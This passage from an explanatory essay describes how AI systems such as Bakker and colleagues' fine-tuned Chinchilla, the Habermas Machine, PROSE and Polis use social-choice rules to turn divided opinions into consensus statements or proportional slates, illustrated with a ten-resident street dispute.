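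The two halves of the definition can conflict. Suppose one draft wins approval from 60 percent of each side, and another from 80 percent of one side and 70 percent of the other. The second draft has more approval on both sides, but only the first has equal approval. Read strictly, Stray's definition favors the first, while maximin applied to the two sides favors the second. Botan and colleagues proved that no rule can always avoid this conflict between helping the least satisfied and closing the gap. Somebody also has to decide what the sides are. If the street has three, C alone is one of them and can veto any text that the others approve. If it has two, for and against full closure, C is one of four people on the losing side, and a text can win 75 percent approval there without mentioning that C cannot walk far.

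## The designer chooses: one statement for the whole group

In Du's audit, nobody could tell which rule a chatbot was following, and the same prompt did not always get the same answer. A designer can remove much of this uncertainty by writing an aggregation rule into the system. A language model still drafts the candidate statements, and a preference predictor estimates how much each person would like each one, but a fixed formula selects the winning statement.

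Anyone can check a formula's result if the system keeps the drafts and the predicted ratings. A shopkeeper who suspects the council's system of favouring bloc A can recompute the winner in a spreadsheet. Before anybody relies on a formula, a designer can also prove things about it that no one can prove about a chatbot's behaviour, for example that the formula treats all residents alike, or that it never selects a statement when everybody prefers another.

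The ten residents also shouldn't have to study voting theory, such as the difference between totals and minimums, before taking part in a discussion of their dispute about cars. Most voters take part in elections without being able to explain exactly how their country converts votes into seats.

A rule fixed in advance is also harder to manipulate, because a designer who chooses it before any comments arrive doesn't know whom it will help. A user who has already seen the result each rule gives, as in Du's audit, is in effect choosing the winner.

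Researchers have built systems of this kind around the utilitarian rule, maximin, and an extension of majority rule. For the street, the utilitarian rule would select S2, maximin would select S3, and the extension of majority rule would select S1.

### Adding up predicted agreement

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, described a system for British political questions, such as whether to lower the speed limit. They worked at the AI company DeepMind and used its language model Chinchilla, which is old by now, but later systems kept much of the procedure:

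1. Four or five people each write a short opinion on the question.
2. The language model reads the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements.
3. A preference predictor takes one person's opinion and one draft at a time, and outputs a number for how strongly that person would agree. For five people, that makes 80 numbers.
4. A formula combines the numbers for each draft into one score, and the system returns the draft with the highest score.

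The researchers trained the predictor on participants' ratings of earlier statements, to tell which of two statements a person with a given opinion had rated higher. They trained the drafting model on statements that participants considered well written, whether or not they agreed with them. This was meant to keep the drafts' positions varied, so that the formula could choose among them.

The formula comes from a family that economists use to describe degrees of concern for the worse-off. A single number $a$, which is zero or more, sets the degree:

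$$W_a(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{u_i(x)^{1-a}}{1-a}.$$

At $a = 0$ this is the sum of the ratings, so the rule is utilitarian. At $a = 1$ the fraction is undefined and is replaced by the sum of the logarithms of the ratings, which ranks the statements in the same order as the Nash product. As $a$ grows without limit, the rule approaches maximin, which ranks each statement by its lowest rating. According to Bakker and colleagues, any welfare function that satisfies six desirable axioms belongs to this family.

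A small gain for someone whose rating is $u$ counts in proportion to $u^{-a}$. Under S2, C's rating is 1 and each member of bloc A has a rating of 8. With $a = 0$, a small gain counts the same for C as for a member of bloc A. With $a = 1$ it counts 8 times as much for C, and with $a = 2$, 64 times as much.

Bakker and colleagues write the formula as a kind of average, which ranks statements in the same order but keeps the scores on the rating scale:

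$$\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i(x)^{1-a}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-a}}.$$

For the street, it gives these scores:

| $a$ | S1 | S2 | S3 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarian) | 6.30 | 7.00 | 5.00 | S2 |
| 0.5 | 4.83 | 6.71 | 5.00 | S2 |
| 1 (Nash product) | 0 | 6.24 | 5.00 | S2 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 5.52 | 5.00 | S2 |
| 2 | 0 | 4.59 | 5.00 | S3 |
| No limit (maximin) | 0 | 1.00 | 5.00 | S3 |

The winner changes from S2 to S3 near $a = 1.8$, where a small gain for C counts about 42 times as much as the same gain for a member of bloc A. If C had rated S2 at 2 instead of 1, the winner would not change until about $a = 3$. A designer who sets $a$ therefore decides whether to favor nine residents or one, and it is hard to think of an argument for 1.7 over 1.9.

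Bakker and colleagues varied $a$ at random during training so that the system would work with any value chosen later. For their main tests, they set it to 0. They also assumed, for simplicity, that the predicted ratings were comparable between people.

The training and tests involved 3,211 people in 746 groups. In over 70 percent of comparisons, groups agreed more, on average, with the selected statements than with statements from ordinary prompted versions of Chinchilla. In another test, participants rated three of the system's statements alongside the opinions of the three other people in their group. They rated their favourite statement above their favourite opinion 65 percent of the time, although people had not written those opinions to please the group.

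On questions that had split a group, every member at least somewhat agreed with the full system's statement in 40.8 percent of rounds, compared with 31.9 percent for the same drafting model without the selection step.

The researchers also ran a test that other designers could copy. They generated some statements from only three or four of the five opinions, without telling anyone. The people left out rated their agreement 0.47 points lower, on a seven-point scale, than the people included. They did not rate the quality of the writing reliably lower, so the statements reflected the particular opinions used and were not just agreeable prose. The drop in agreement is fairly small for people whose opinions were completely ignored, perhaps because somebody else in the group often held a similar view.

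The results were less encouraging when the researchers compared rules. The appendix to *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* describes an experiment in which groups rated statements that the system had selected under the utilitarian rule, the Nash product and maximin. Each rule's selections should have done best by that rule's own standard, so the maximin selections, for example, should have had the highest minimum ratings. None of the three showed the expected advantage. The only difference that was clearly more than chance was the opposite of what was expected, with the utilitarian selections getting higher minimum ratings than the maximin selections.

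Bakker and colleagues suggest that the utilitarian selections already pleased the dissenters, which left maximin little room to improve on them. Another possible reason is that maximin relies on the prediction for a single person, so one error can decide the result, while errors partly cancel out when everyone's predictions are added together.

Whatever the reason, a designer who had set $a$ high and promised to protect the least satisfied would not have kept the promise. People could find this out only because the rule was explicit, which let them check the prediction that followed from it against the ratings and see that it was wrong. This is a good argument for built-in rules, as long as somebody tests them.

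### The Habermas Machine

Two years later, an overlapping team replaced the formula with a voting method. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named their system the Habermas Machine after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who held that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement. The machine also drafts 16 candidate statements and predicts how much each participant would like each one. It then ranks the statements for each participant by predicted score and combines the rankings using the Schulze method.

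The Schulze method first compares the statements in pairs. When one statement beats every other, as S1 does on the street, the method selects it, as majority rule would.

The Schulze method also gives an answer when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose four residents rank the statements S1, S2, S3, another three rank them S2, S3, S1, and the last three rank them S3, S1, S2. Then S1 beats S2 by seven to three, S2 beats S3 by seven to three, and S3 beats S1 by six to four. The method compares chains of victories, and a chain's strength is the number of winning votes in its narrowest victory. S1 is connected to S3 by two victories with seven votes each, so that chain has strength 7. S3's direct victory over S1 has strength 6, so S1 ranks above S3. S1 also ranks above S2, because its direct victory has strength 7 and the chain from S2 back to S1 through S3 has strength 6. S1 therefore wins,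 and the method in effect sets aside the narrowest majority, which preferred S3 to S1.

Tessler and colleagues wanted a rule under which near copies of a statement do not split the vote, a property called independence of clones. It matters because a language model asked for 16 drafts may well produce several that are almost the same. Suppose three of the drafts are versions of S1, and two members of bloc A like each version best. If the system only counted first choices, each version would get two votes and S2 would win with the shopkeepers' three. Under the Schulze method, each version of S1 still beats S2 by six to four, so one of them wins. (Adding up ratings has the same advantage, since a copy of a statement takes nothing away from the original's total.)

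*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for replacing ratings with rankings: strength of preference is hard to compare between people, and adding ratings may reward those who exaggerate. A ranking limits what exaggeration can achieve. If a shopkeeper writes that full closure would ruin the whole town, the predictor may lower the shopkeeper's score for S1 from 1 to 0, but S1 was already last in the shopkeeper's ranking, so the ranking doesn't change. The disadvantage, as with majority rule, is that the method ignores how much each person has at stake.

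In the experiments, the machine ran its simulated election several times to produce a few statements. The participants then ranked these, and the Schulze method picked a winner from their real rankings. Each participant wrote a private critique of the winner. The machine drafted new statements from the opinions, the first winner and the critiques, and the participants ranked again. Finally, they chose between the first winner and the revised one.

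On the street, the shopkeepers could use their critiques to explain about deliveries, and C could explain about walking. A critique can help the minority by changing the drafts or what bloc A wants. But it doesn't give them more votes, and the second election follows the same rule as the first, so bloc A could still outvote the other four.

The study had 5,734 participants, mostly in groups of five. To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. The mediators received training and earned a bonus each time the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time and the human's 44 percent. The machine's statements were longer, but participants still agreed with them more after an adjustment for length. A separate panel of 155 judges rated the machine's statements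 clearer and better at capturing the majority's perspective. Their ratings showed no reliable difference between the machine's and the mediators' statements in whether they included the minority's perspective.

The mediators were not professionals, and this experiment had no critique round. The comparison also provides little evidence about the Schulze method in particular, because the human mediators differed from the machine in every other way too. Tessler, Evans and colleagues report from tests with parts of the system removed that the simulated election contributed most to participants' approval, but this result doesn't separate the effect of the rule from that of the predictor.

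People preferred the statement revised after the critique round 64 to 68 percent of the time, across three sets of groups with 1,692 participants. To check that they didn't simply like the later text or the one they had worked for, the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then compare statements written using the critiques with statements written without them. The groups ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

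People's own views also moved closer together after the sessions, and the share of groups that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent in the first set. This did not happen among 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions. The majority side gained support in 29 to 32 percent of the rounds that began with disagreement, and the minority side in 20 to 26 percent. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that people moved because they had seen more statements leaning towards the majority. Still, if a statement can change people's views, the rule that selects the statement may affect those views too. An online citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population, gave similar results on endorsement and convergence.

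The finding on minorities bears most directly on the choice of rule. For each question, the researchers used software to place every opinion and group statement on a line from "no" to "yes". They estimated how much weight the minority's opinions had in the position of the group statement. On average, minorities made up 29 percent of the members of divided groups. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, which rose to 0.36 after the critiques.

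So a system with a majority-style rule produced first statements that looked proportional, even though on the street the same rule selects S1, which gives the minority almost nothing. This is probably because the drafts already blended the participants' views. If all 16 drafts on the street included some arrangement for deliveries, the Schulze method would have to select one that did. The 0.29 is therefore a result of the whole system with these drafts and these people. The rule alone doesn't guarantee it, and a designer who wanted a guarantee would need a different system, such as one that returns a slate of statements.

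The measure also captures only a statement's position, not its content. A statement could be 29 percent of the way towards the minority because it states the majority's view mildly, without mentioning any of the minority's reasons. Tessler and colleagues present the increase to 0.36 as a safeguard against the tyranny of the majority. But the revised statements give the minority too much weight by a strictly proportional standard, and someone who favours maximin might think they still give it too little.

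### Applying the rule to every word

Both systems apply their rule only after the language model has written complete drafts. If every draft leaves out C's difficulty in walking, no rule can select one that mentions it. Blair and Larson (2026) argue in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* that this gives the model a new kind of control over the agenda. Their method instead applies the rule while the model is writing.

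A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Blair and Larson prompt a model with one person's opinion and ask how probable each token would be in a statement of that opinion. They treat a high probability as a sign that the person would approve. Person $i$'s score for a statement made of the tokens $w_1, w_2, \dots$ is, up to a constant factor,

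$$U_i(x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi_i(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the probability from the model with $i$'s opinion in its prompt. The method looks for the statement whose lowest score is highest, which is maximin. (The "MDP" in the title stands for Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a series of choices in which each one depends on the current state, in this case the text so far.)

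In the paper's small example, one person wants solar power, another wants nuclear power, and the statement begins "We should". The table gives the probability of each ending for the two people.

| Ending, in brief | Solar supporter | Nuclear supporter | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean energy, with a diverse portfolio | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Clean energy, with solar first | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
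| Nuclear power | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| No decision for now | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Maximin selects the diverse portfolio. The figures in the first row come from multiplying the probabilities of two steps. Both people give 0.7 to "invest in clean energy", and then one gives 0.8 and the other 0.9 to "with a diverse portfolio".

A real statement has too many possible continuations to check them all, so Blair and Larson use two shortcuts. Beam search keeps the four best unfinished statements, extends each by one token in several ways, and again keeps the best four. Finite lookahead tries continuations several tokens long, then commits to the first token of the best one. A system that considered only the next word might keep choosing evasive ones. Looking further ahead lets it accept a disputed phrase if a suitable qualification follows.

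To compare methods, they measured the perplexity of each statement for the least satisfied participant. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. A value of 3 is equivalent, on average, to guessing among three equally likely tokens. On three questions from the Habermas Machine's dataset, beam search averaged 2.87, finite lookahead 4.18, and selecting the best of four complete drafts 6.35. A version of the Habermas Machine that used the same language model scored 9.67, and the original machine's statements scored 15.69.

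These gaps are weaker evidence than their size suggests, because the search was trying to minimize nearly the same quantity that the test measured, with the same model. The Habermas Machine had a different objective, and a different model had written its original statements. The appendix to *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* reports a more informative test, in which another AI model, GPT-4.1, ranked the statements from six methods on behalf of each participant. The test recorded the worst rank that each statement received. Beam search averaged 5.07 and the Habermas Machine 5.40, where 6 is the worst possible, a small difference given how much the results varied. Selecting the best of 50 complete drafts did much better, at 3.33.

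That winning method is essentially Bakker and colleagues' procedure with a different predictor and with maximin in place of the total. Its success suggests that a designer who wants to help the least satisfied can get most of the benefit by writing many drafts and applying maximin at the end. This conclusion is tentative because the measures all come from language models and no participants rated the statements.

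One of the sample statements shows how the measure can mislead. On the question "Are we living in a golden age of democracy?", two of the five participants answered yes and another was fairly positive about Western countries. Beam search produced a statement that begins "We are not living in a golden age of democracy". The participants who answered yes would be unlikely to accept that as common ground. Beam search possibly chose it because predictable wording scores better on perplexity, and most of that sentence repeats the question.

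In a test using the views of 41 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, the statement with the best score described housing, public transport, mental health, roads and inclusion in general terms. The Habermas Machine's statement scored far worse but included traffic cameras, tenants' rights and arts education. This fits the older complaint that maximin favours bland texts, although it is only one case.

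Blair and Larson also propose a lottery over statements, for which they can prove a form of fairness. The lottery gives each statement $x$ a probability $p(x)$, chosen to make the product of everyone's expected satisfaction as large as possible:

$$\max_p \; \prod_{i=1}^{n} \sum_x p(x)\, u_i(x).$$

The resulting lottery is in what game theorists call the core. This means that no group of residents could leave with its share of the probability and make at least one of its members better off without making any of them worse off. If three of the ten residents left, for example, they would decide the outcome with probability 3/10 and get nothing otherwise.

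With the street's ratings, and 0 standing for getting nothing, the core rules out two of the three statements:

- If S1 is certain, each shopkeeper gets 1. The three shopkeepers could leave and choose S2 with probability 3/10, which is worth 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 to each of them.
- If S3 is certain, everyone gets 5. Bloc A and the shopkeepers could leave together and choose S2 with probability 9/10, which is worth 7.2 to each member of bloc A and 6.3 to each shopkeeper.
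- If S2 is certain, no group can do better by leaving. C alone could choose S3 with probability 1/10, but that is worth only 0.5, and C already gets 1.

The lottery that maximizes the product selects S2 about 93.5 percent of the time and S3 the remaining 6.5 percent. The core is attractive partly because it compares each person's ratings only with that person's other ratings.

The proof is harder to apply to real text. With just two options at each of 50 tokens, there are about a quadrillion possible statements, and the method requires everyone to rate each one. Blair and Larson reduce the number by choosing whole blocks of words at a time. The guarantee then covers only the statements that remain, and they prove that the loss from leaving out the others has no upper limit. They checked the core on an artificial example with three options at each of four steps. They have no such guarantee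 for a single statement produced by search. A council might also struggle to explain to C that the street's recommendation came from a random draw, even a fair one.

### Does the designer have the right to choose?

The DeepMind team had good technical reasons for switching from adding up ratings to the Schulze method. The same switch would change the street's recommendation from S2 to S1, though nobody there had asked for it and probably nobody would notice. Expertise in voting theory lets designers explain what each rule does, but it doesn't give them authority over other people's disputes.

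Cohen and Kugelberg (2025), in their *Science* letter *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, argue that people's trust in the Habermas Machine may come from misunderstanding design choices such as its ranking method. Participants' approval of the results may therefore not justify the designer's choice, because people who think they are getting a neutral summary have not agreed to majority rule.

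Spang and Coeckelbergh object to another of the designers' choices, equal votes, in *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*. On the street, weighting votes by stakes would make S2 win instead of S1. A designer in London cannot know that C has trouble walking, so this weighting would need information that only people on the street have.

The designers' best reply is that the rule is a setting users can change. Bakker and colleagues point out that the welfare function in their procedure can be chosen when the system is used. Tessler, Evans and colleagues call the aggregation mechanism a "transparent lever" and say an organizer could use it to amplify minority voices. On this view, the designer supplies a set of working rules, and the council or the residents pick one. This is an advantage over an ordinary chatbot, whose leaning towards one kind of option is hidden in its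 training.

An explicit rule also gives people something specific to object to. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* opens with the system that allocated donated kidneys in the United States in the early 2000s. The system considered time on the waiting list and the years of life a transplant was expected to add, and critics asked whether that was unfair to older patients. After public consultations, a new formula weighed ten variables, and doctors and patient groups widely praised it. The process took 20 years, which would be too long for a decision about a street.

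But somebody still has to choose the setting, and the essay leaves open who should train and deploy such systems. A council official has a better claim than a software company to choose for the street, but may also want a particular result. With the drafts and predicted ratings on file, the official could work out the winner for every value of $a$ and then announce the value that produces that result. To prevent this, the council would have to publish its setting before the first comment arrives. It would also have to check that the setting has the intended effect, since switching from utilitarian to maximin in Bakker and colleagues' experiment did not help the least satisfied participants.

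## The designer chooses: several statements in proportion to support

The Habermas Machine and similar systems return one text for the whole group. In the street example, a council that receives S2 learns about a compromise, but not that six of the ten residents wanted full closure or that one depends on a car. Some researchers conclude that a divided group should not get a common statement. Their systems return a slate, a short set of statements that together represent the group and may contradict one another. The designer still builds in the aggregation rule, which now represents views in proportion to their support.

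Such a rule needs a careful definition because nobody gives the system a list of blocs and their sizes. The system has to infer from people's opinions which groups exist and which are large enough to be represented.

### Which groups earn a place

Election theorists faced a similar problem with committees, where every sizeable group of voters should have somebody it approves of among the winners. Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, apply the theorists' condition, justified representation, to online comments. If there are $n$ people and the slate has room for $k$ statements, a group of at least $n/k$ people is big enough to claim one of them. If the members of such a group all approve some statement in common, at least one of them must approve something on the slate. Write $A_i$ for the statements that person $i$ approves and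 $W$ for the slate. Then there must be no group $G$ with

$$|G| \ge \frac{n}{k}, \qquad \bigcap_{i \in G} A_i \neq \emptyset, \qquad A_i \cap W = \emptyset \ \text{ for every } i \in G.$$

The definition counts any set of people who approve the same statement as a bloc, whether or not they think of themselves as a group, so it doesn't need a list of blocs.

Suppose each resident of the street approves only his or her favourite of the three statements, which is S1 for bloc A, S2 for the shopkeepers and S3 for C. The length of the slate then determines who is sure of a place:

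| Statements on the slate | People needed to claim one | Blocs sure of a place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 5 | A |
| 3 | 4 | A |
| 4 | 3 | A and B |
| 5 to 9 | 2 | A and B |
| 10 | 1 | A, B and C |

The shopkeepers are 30 percent of the street, but a slate of three can leave them out because it guarantees a statement only to groups that make up at least a third of the residents. C is guaranteed a statement only if the slate has at least as many statements as the street has residents. A designer who sets $k$ at 3 because officials are busy is also choosing to let the slate omit the shopkeepers' view.

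Justified representation asks for very little, even from a long slate. Ten statements, of which one calls for full closure, one for a delivery slot and eight for C's access by car, would satisfy it, since everyone approves something. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, therefore define a stricter condition, balanced justified representation. It requires a way of matching each person to one statement on the slate so that every statement gets the same number of people, up to rounding. It also uses ratings instead of approvals. With $\omega(i)$ for the statement matched to person $i$, there must be no group $G$, statement $x$ and rating $\theta$ with

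$$|G| \ge \frac{n}{k} \quad \text{and} \quad u_i(x) \ge \theta > u_i(\omega(i)) \ \text{ for every } i \in G.$$

In other words, suppose a group is large enough to earn a statement, and all its members rate some statement at 7 or more. Then at least one member must get a statement they rate at 7 or more. The same goes for any other rating. The slate with eight pleas for C's car fails this test because seven other residents would each have to accept one of those pleas as their own statement.

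The condition applies one threshold to the whole group, so it depends on comparing how satisfied different people are, as maximin does. Fish and colleagues considered a stronger condition without the common threshold, under which no large enough group may unanimously prefer another statement to the ones its members got. They rejected it because sometimes no slate can satisfy it.

### Building a slate step by step

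Fish and colleagues build their slates using two kinds of query to a language model. A discriminative query asks how a given person would rate a given statement, which is what a preference predictor estimates. A generative query names a set of people and a number $r$, and asks for the statement whose $r$-th highest rating among them is as high as possible. When $r$ is the size of the set, the model has to find a statement everyone can accept, whereas when $r$ is 1, it needs only a statement that one person rates very highly.

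The algorithm then repeats four steps until the slate is full:

1. Ask for the statement whose $r$-th highest rating among the remaining people is highest, with $r = n/k$.
2. Add that statement to the slate.
3. Match it to the $n/k$ remaining people who like it most.
4. Remove those people and start again with the rest.

If the slate for the street has two statements, each has to serve five people. The fifth-highest rating is 10 for S1, 8 for S2 and 5 for S3, so S1 goes on the slate and the algorithm removes five members of bloc A. The sixth member, the shopkeepers and C remain. The lowest rating among them is 0 for S1, 1 for S2 and 5 for S3, so the second statement is S3. The table gives the results for the four slate lengths that divide the street's ten people evenly.

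| Length | Slate | Who gets what |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S3 | Everyone gets S3 |
| 2 | S1, S3 | Five of bloc A get S1, the other five residents S3 |
| 5 | S1 three times, S2, S3 | Bloc A gets S1, two shopkeepers S2, the third shopkeeper and C S3 |
| 10 | S1 six times, S2 three times, S3 | All residents get their favourite |

A slate of one is the maximin choice. (In practice a language model would write several different texts in favour of closure instead of repeating S1, perhaps one about clean air and one about children's safety.)

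If the model answers every query perfectly, the slate always satisfies balanced justified representation. To see why, suppose a group of $n/k$ people all rate some statement $x$ at 7 or more, but each is assigned a statement they rate below 7. At the start of the round in which the algorithm removed the first member of this group, the whole group was still present, so $x$ had at least $n/k$ ratings of 7 or more. The statement the algorithm chose must therefore also have had at least $n/k$ ratings of 7 or more. The algorithm then removed the people who liked that statement most, all of whom rated it 7 or more. That first member was one of them, which contradicts the assumption. The guarantee covers every statement that anyone could have written, not only those that participants submitted.

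Language models can read only so much at once, which is a problem for large groups. Fish and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee even plain justified representation if each generative query covers slightly fewer than $n/k$ people. With queries that cover an eighth of the group, the guarantee may take a number of queries that grows exponentially with $n/k$. Their proofs use contrived cases, though, in which every small set of people has a statement that they like and nobody else does. Real opinions are more orderly. Let $d$ be the largest number of people for whom every possible subset has a statement that appeals to that subset and not to the others. A random sample of roughly

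$$k^4\left(d + \log\frac{k}{\delta}\right)$$

people, times a constant, is then enough, with a probability of failure of at most $\delta$. The sample doesn't grow with $n$, so a national consultation would need no longer prompts than a town's. But $k^4$ is already 625 for a slate of five, so the result is of no help to a group of a hundred.

### Five statements on abortion

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues tested the algorithm on abortion policy, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer the queries. A sample of 100 US residents answered open questions, summarized their own position, and rated five example statements on a seven-level scale from "very poorly" to "exceptionally". When the researchers hid one of these ratings and had the model predict it, the model was off by 0.93 levels on average. It correctly predicted which of two different ratings was higher 86.7 percent of the time. It was worse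 at identifying people who might agree with each other, so the researchers used clustering software for that and had the model write the statements.

Of the five statements on the final slate, three were clearly pro-choice and one was pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 residents rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 of them to each statement to make the average rating as high as possible. Of the 100 residents, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Only one chose a level below "well", the midpoint of the scale.

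For comparison, Fish and colleagues gave GPT-4o all the answers and simply asked for five representative statements. With this control slate, 78 people gave their statement one of the top two ratings, nearly as many as the 84 for the algorithm's slate. Most of the satisfaction therefore seems to come from having five statements to match people with, and from a capable model. Matching helps both slates because it gives people a statement they rated highly, as far as the equal numbers per statement allow. Across all ten statements, the average rating was 2.74 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 5.31 for the algorithm's matched statements.

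A test closer to the definition counts how many people could jointly complain. For each slate, Fish and colleagues looked for the largest group that could object by pointing to a statement from the rival slate. That group had five people for the algorithm's slate and nine for GPT-4o's. A violation requires a group of at least 20, so GPT-4o's slate, which came from an ordinary prompt, also passed. However, five rival statements are a small sample of everything that somebody might have proposed.

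For important decisions, Fish and colleagues recommend a check that does not depend on the model. Participants would vote on the slate and on one another's statements, and the organizers would adopt the slate only if none of those statements revealed a violation.

### A budget of words

Equal places for statements are a crude way to share out a text, because one statement can be three times as long as another. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, divide the words instead. Their system, PROSE (short for Proportional Slate Engine), has a total budget of $B$ words, and each person controls an equal part of it. A statement of $c$ words needs the support of

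$$\frac{c \cdot n}{B}$$

people, rounded up, so $x$ percent of the users control $x$ percent of the words. With 100 words for the street, bloc A controls 60, the shopkeepers 30 and C 10. Ten words are enough for "I cannot walk far, so please keep access by car." C thus gets a place in a text that an official can read in half a minute, without waiting for a slate of ten statements.

PROSE first looks for statements of different lengths that would get the top rating from enough people to justify including them. It adds each one it finds and removes the people whose support was used to include it. When it finds no more, it lowers the required rating by one level and searches again.

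Boehmer and colleagues also drop the assumption of perfect answers and describe the model's mistakes with four numbers. Predicted ratings are off by at most $\beta$ levels. A generated statement wins at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the supporters that the best possible one would have, and they may like it up to $\delta$ levels less. Finally, GPT-4o tends to write less than the limit allows, so the comparison covers only statements up to a fraction $\mu$ of that limit. With these errors, a more thorough version of the algorithm still guarantees that no group has a serious complaint. A complaint is serious if the group is at least

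$$\frac{1}{\gamma\mu}$$

times the normal size and all its members fall more than $2\beta + \delta$ levels short of the rating they could have had. If $\beta$ is 1, $\delta$ is 0, and $\gamma$ and $\mu$ are both 0.8, the group must be 1.56 times as large as usual and fall more than two levels short.

No algorithm can do much better. Boehmer and colleagues prove that, with the same errors, none can guarantee a tolerance below $2\beta + \delta$. Nor can any guarantee a size factor as low as

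$$\frac{1}{\mu} \cdot \frac{|W|}{\gamma |W| + 1}$$

for a slate of $|W|$ statements, and this approaches $1/(\gamma\mu)$ as the slate gets longer. A designer therefore cannot make up for a poor preference predictor with a cleverer procedure. The guarantee is also fragile, because $\beta$ is the largest possible error and not the average one. On a six-level scale, a single prediction that could be three levels off raises the tolerance to six levels, and the guarantee then rules out nothing. In simulations with random errors, the algorithm did far better than this worst case.

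Boehmer and colleagues tested PROSE on four datasets of real text. Three were sets of 80 patient reviews, two about a birth control drug and one about an obesity drug, and each slate was limited to 160 words. The fourth held comments from 41 residents of Bowling Green, with a limit of 164 words. A separate procedure, also using GPT-4o, estimated how each person would rate the statement assigned to them on a scale from 1 to 6; nobody asked the reviewers or residents themselves. The table gives the average estimate and, in brackets, the share of 100 rival statements that revealed a violation of balanced justified representation.

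| Method | Birth control, even mix of ratings | Birth control, uneven mix | Obesity drug | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 (19%) | 3.87 (14%) | 3.39 (10%) | 3.54 (5%) |
| PROSE with five statements of any length | 3.05 (31%) | 3.11 (34%) | 3.20 (20%) | 2.76 (22%) |
| One statement per cluster of opinions | 3.14 (30%) | 3.28 (23%) | 3.02 (17%) | 2.79 (37%) |
| GPT-4o, given the comments | 2.76 (65%) | 3.10 (36%) | 2.75 (39%) | 3.06 (13%) |
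| GPT-4o, given only the topic | 2.58 (68%) | 2.77 (41%) | 3.15 (19%) | 2.54 (32%) |

PROSE came first in every column, though for the obesity drug its lead over the second and last methods could be chance. The violation rates probably make PROSE look better than it is, because the rival statements came from its own run and it had already had a chance to add them. Even so, between 5 and 19 percent of the rival statements revealed a violation, so its slates fell short of the theoretical guarantee for perfect queries.

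The oddest result is in the obesity column, where GPT-4o scored higher without the reviews than with them. A slate can evidently look representative even when the system has not read anyone's opinion.

### Bridging: what opposed groups both accept

Bridging systems do nearly the opposite. They favour statements that win approval across groups that usually disagree, and they pass over statements that only one side supports. The best-known example is Polis, an open-source platform that Taiwan used in a consultation on how to regulate Uber. Participants submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. The software places people with similar votes near each other on a plane, divides them into groups, and scores each statement by multiplying the groups' agreement rates:

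$$\prod_{g} \frac{a_g(x) + 1}{v_g(x) + 2}.$$

Here $a_g(x)$ is the number of people in group $g$ who agree with $x$, and $v_g(x)$ is the number who voted on it. The added 1 and 2 pull the rate towards one half when a group has cast few votes. The Computational Democracy Project, which created Polis, points out that one small group united against a statement can keep the statement's score low. With three groups and plenty of votes, 75 percent agreement in each group gives a score of about 0.42, while agreement of 100, 100 and 20 percent gives about 0.20.

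On the street, suppose Polis puts bloc A in one group and everybody else in another, and that residents agree with any statement they rate 6 or higher. The scores are

$$\text{S1}: \tfrac{7}{8} \cdot \tfrac{1}{6} \approx 0.15, \qquad \text{S2}: \tfrac{7}{8} \cdot \tfrac{4}{6} \approx 0.58, \qquad \text{S3}: \tfrac{1}{8} \cdot \tfrac{1}{6} \approx 0.02.$$

Bridging puts S2 first. Fish and colleagues' slate of two consists of S1 and S3, and leaves S2 out. (If a rating of 5 is enough for an "agree", S3 wins the bridging contest with 0.73.)

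C's dislike of S2 hardly counts, because C shares a group with three shopkeepers who like it. Polis could not form three groups here. Gelauff (2026) explains in *It Takes Three to Converse* that the software considers only two groups when there are so few participants, and never more than five. It also never considers a single group, so it looks for a division even where people mostly agree. Gelauff studied 119 Polis conversations and, where possible, recalculated the number of groups from the final votes. The result matched the number Polis had reported in 70 of 112 cases. Neither number is necessarily right, but the bridging score depends on the groups, so a different division can change which statements count as common ground.

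Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, uses bridging without fixed groups. It uses past ratings to estimate where each rater stands, and shows a note publicly when raters who usually disagree find it helpful. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), researchers used Polis's score to select principles for a language model from those the public had written. In both cases the result applies to everybody, which is a good reason to reject statements that only one side accepts. A report to the council needs that filter less. The critical study *Computing Consensus* argues that the technologists behind Polis are also "producing a particular idea of what democracy is". A designer who chooses bridging has decided, among other things, that showing agreement matters more than showing what different people want.

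### Comparing the ways to select

Revel and colleagues measured how many people each approach leaves out. They used comments on campus protests from Remesh, a platform where participants answer questions in their own words and vote on some of the other answers. For each of ten questions, they selected eight comments by one of three scores: the number of approvals, the lowest approval rate among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning participants (a bridging score), or a rating from Google's Perspective software for qualities such as curiosity and respect. They then repeated the selection, this time requiring justified representation. A participant who approved none of the eight comments counted as unrepresented.

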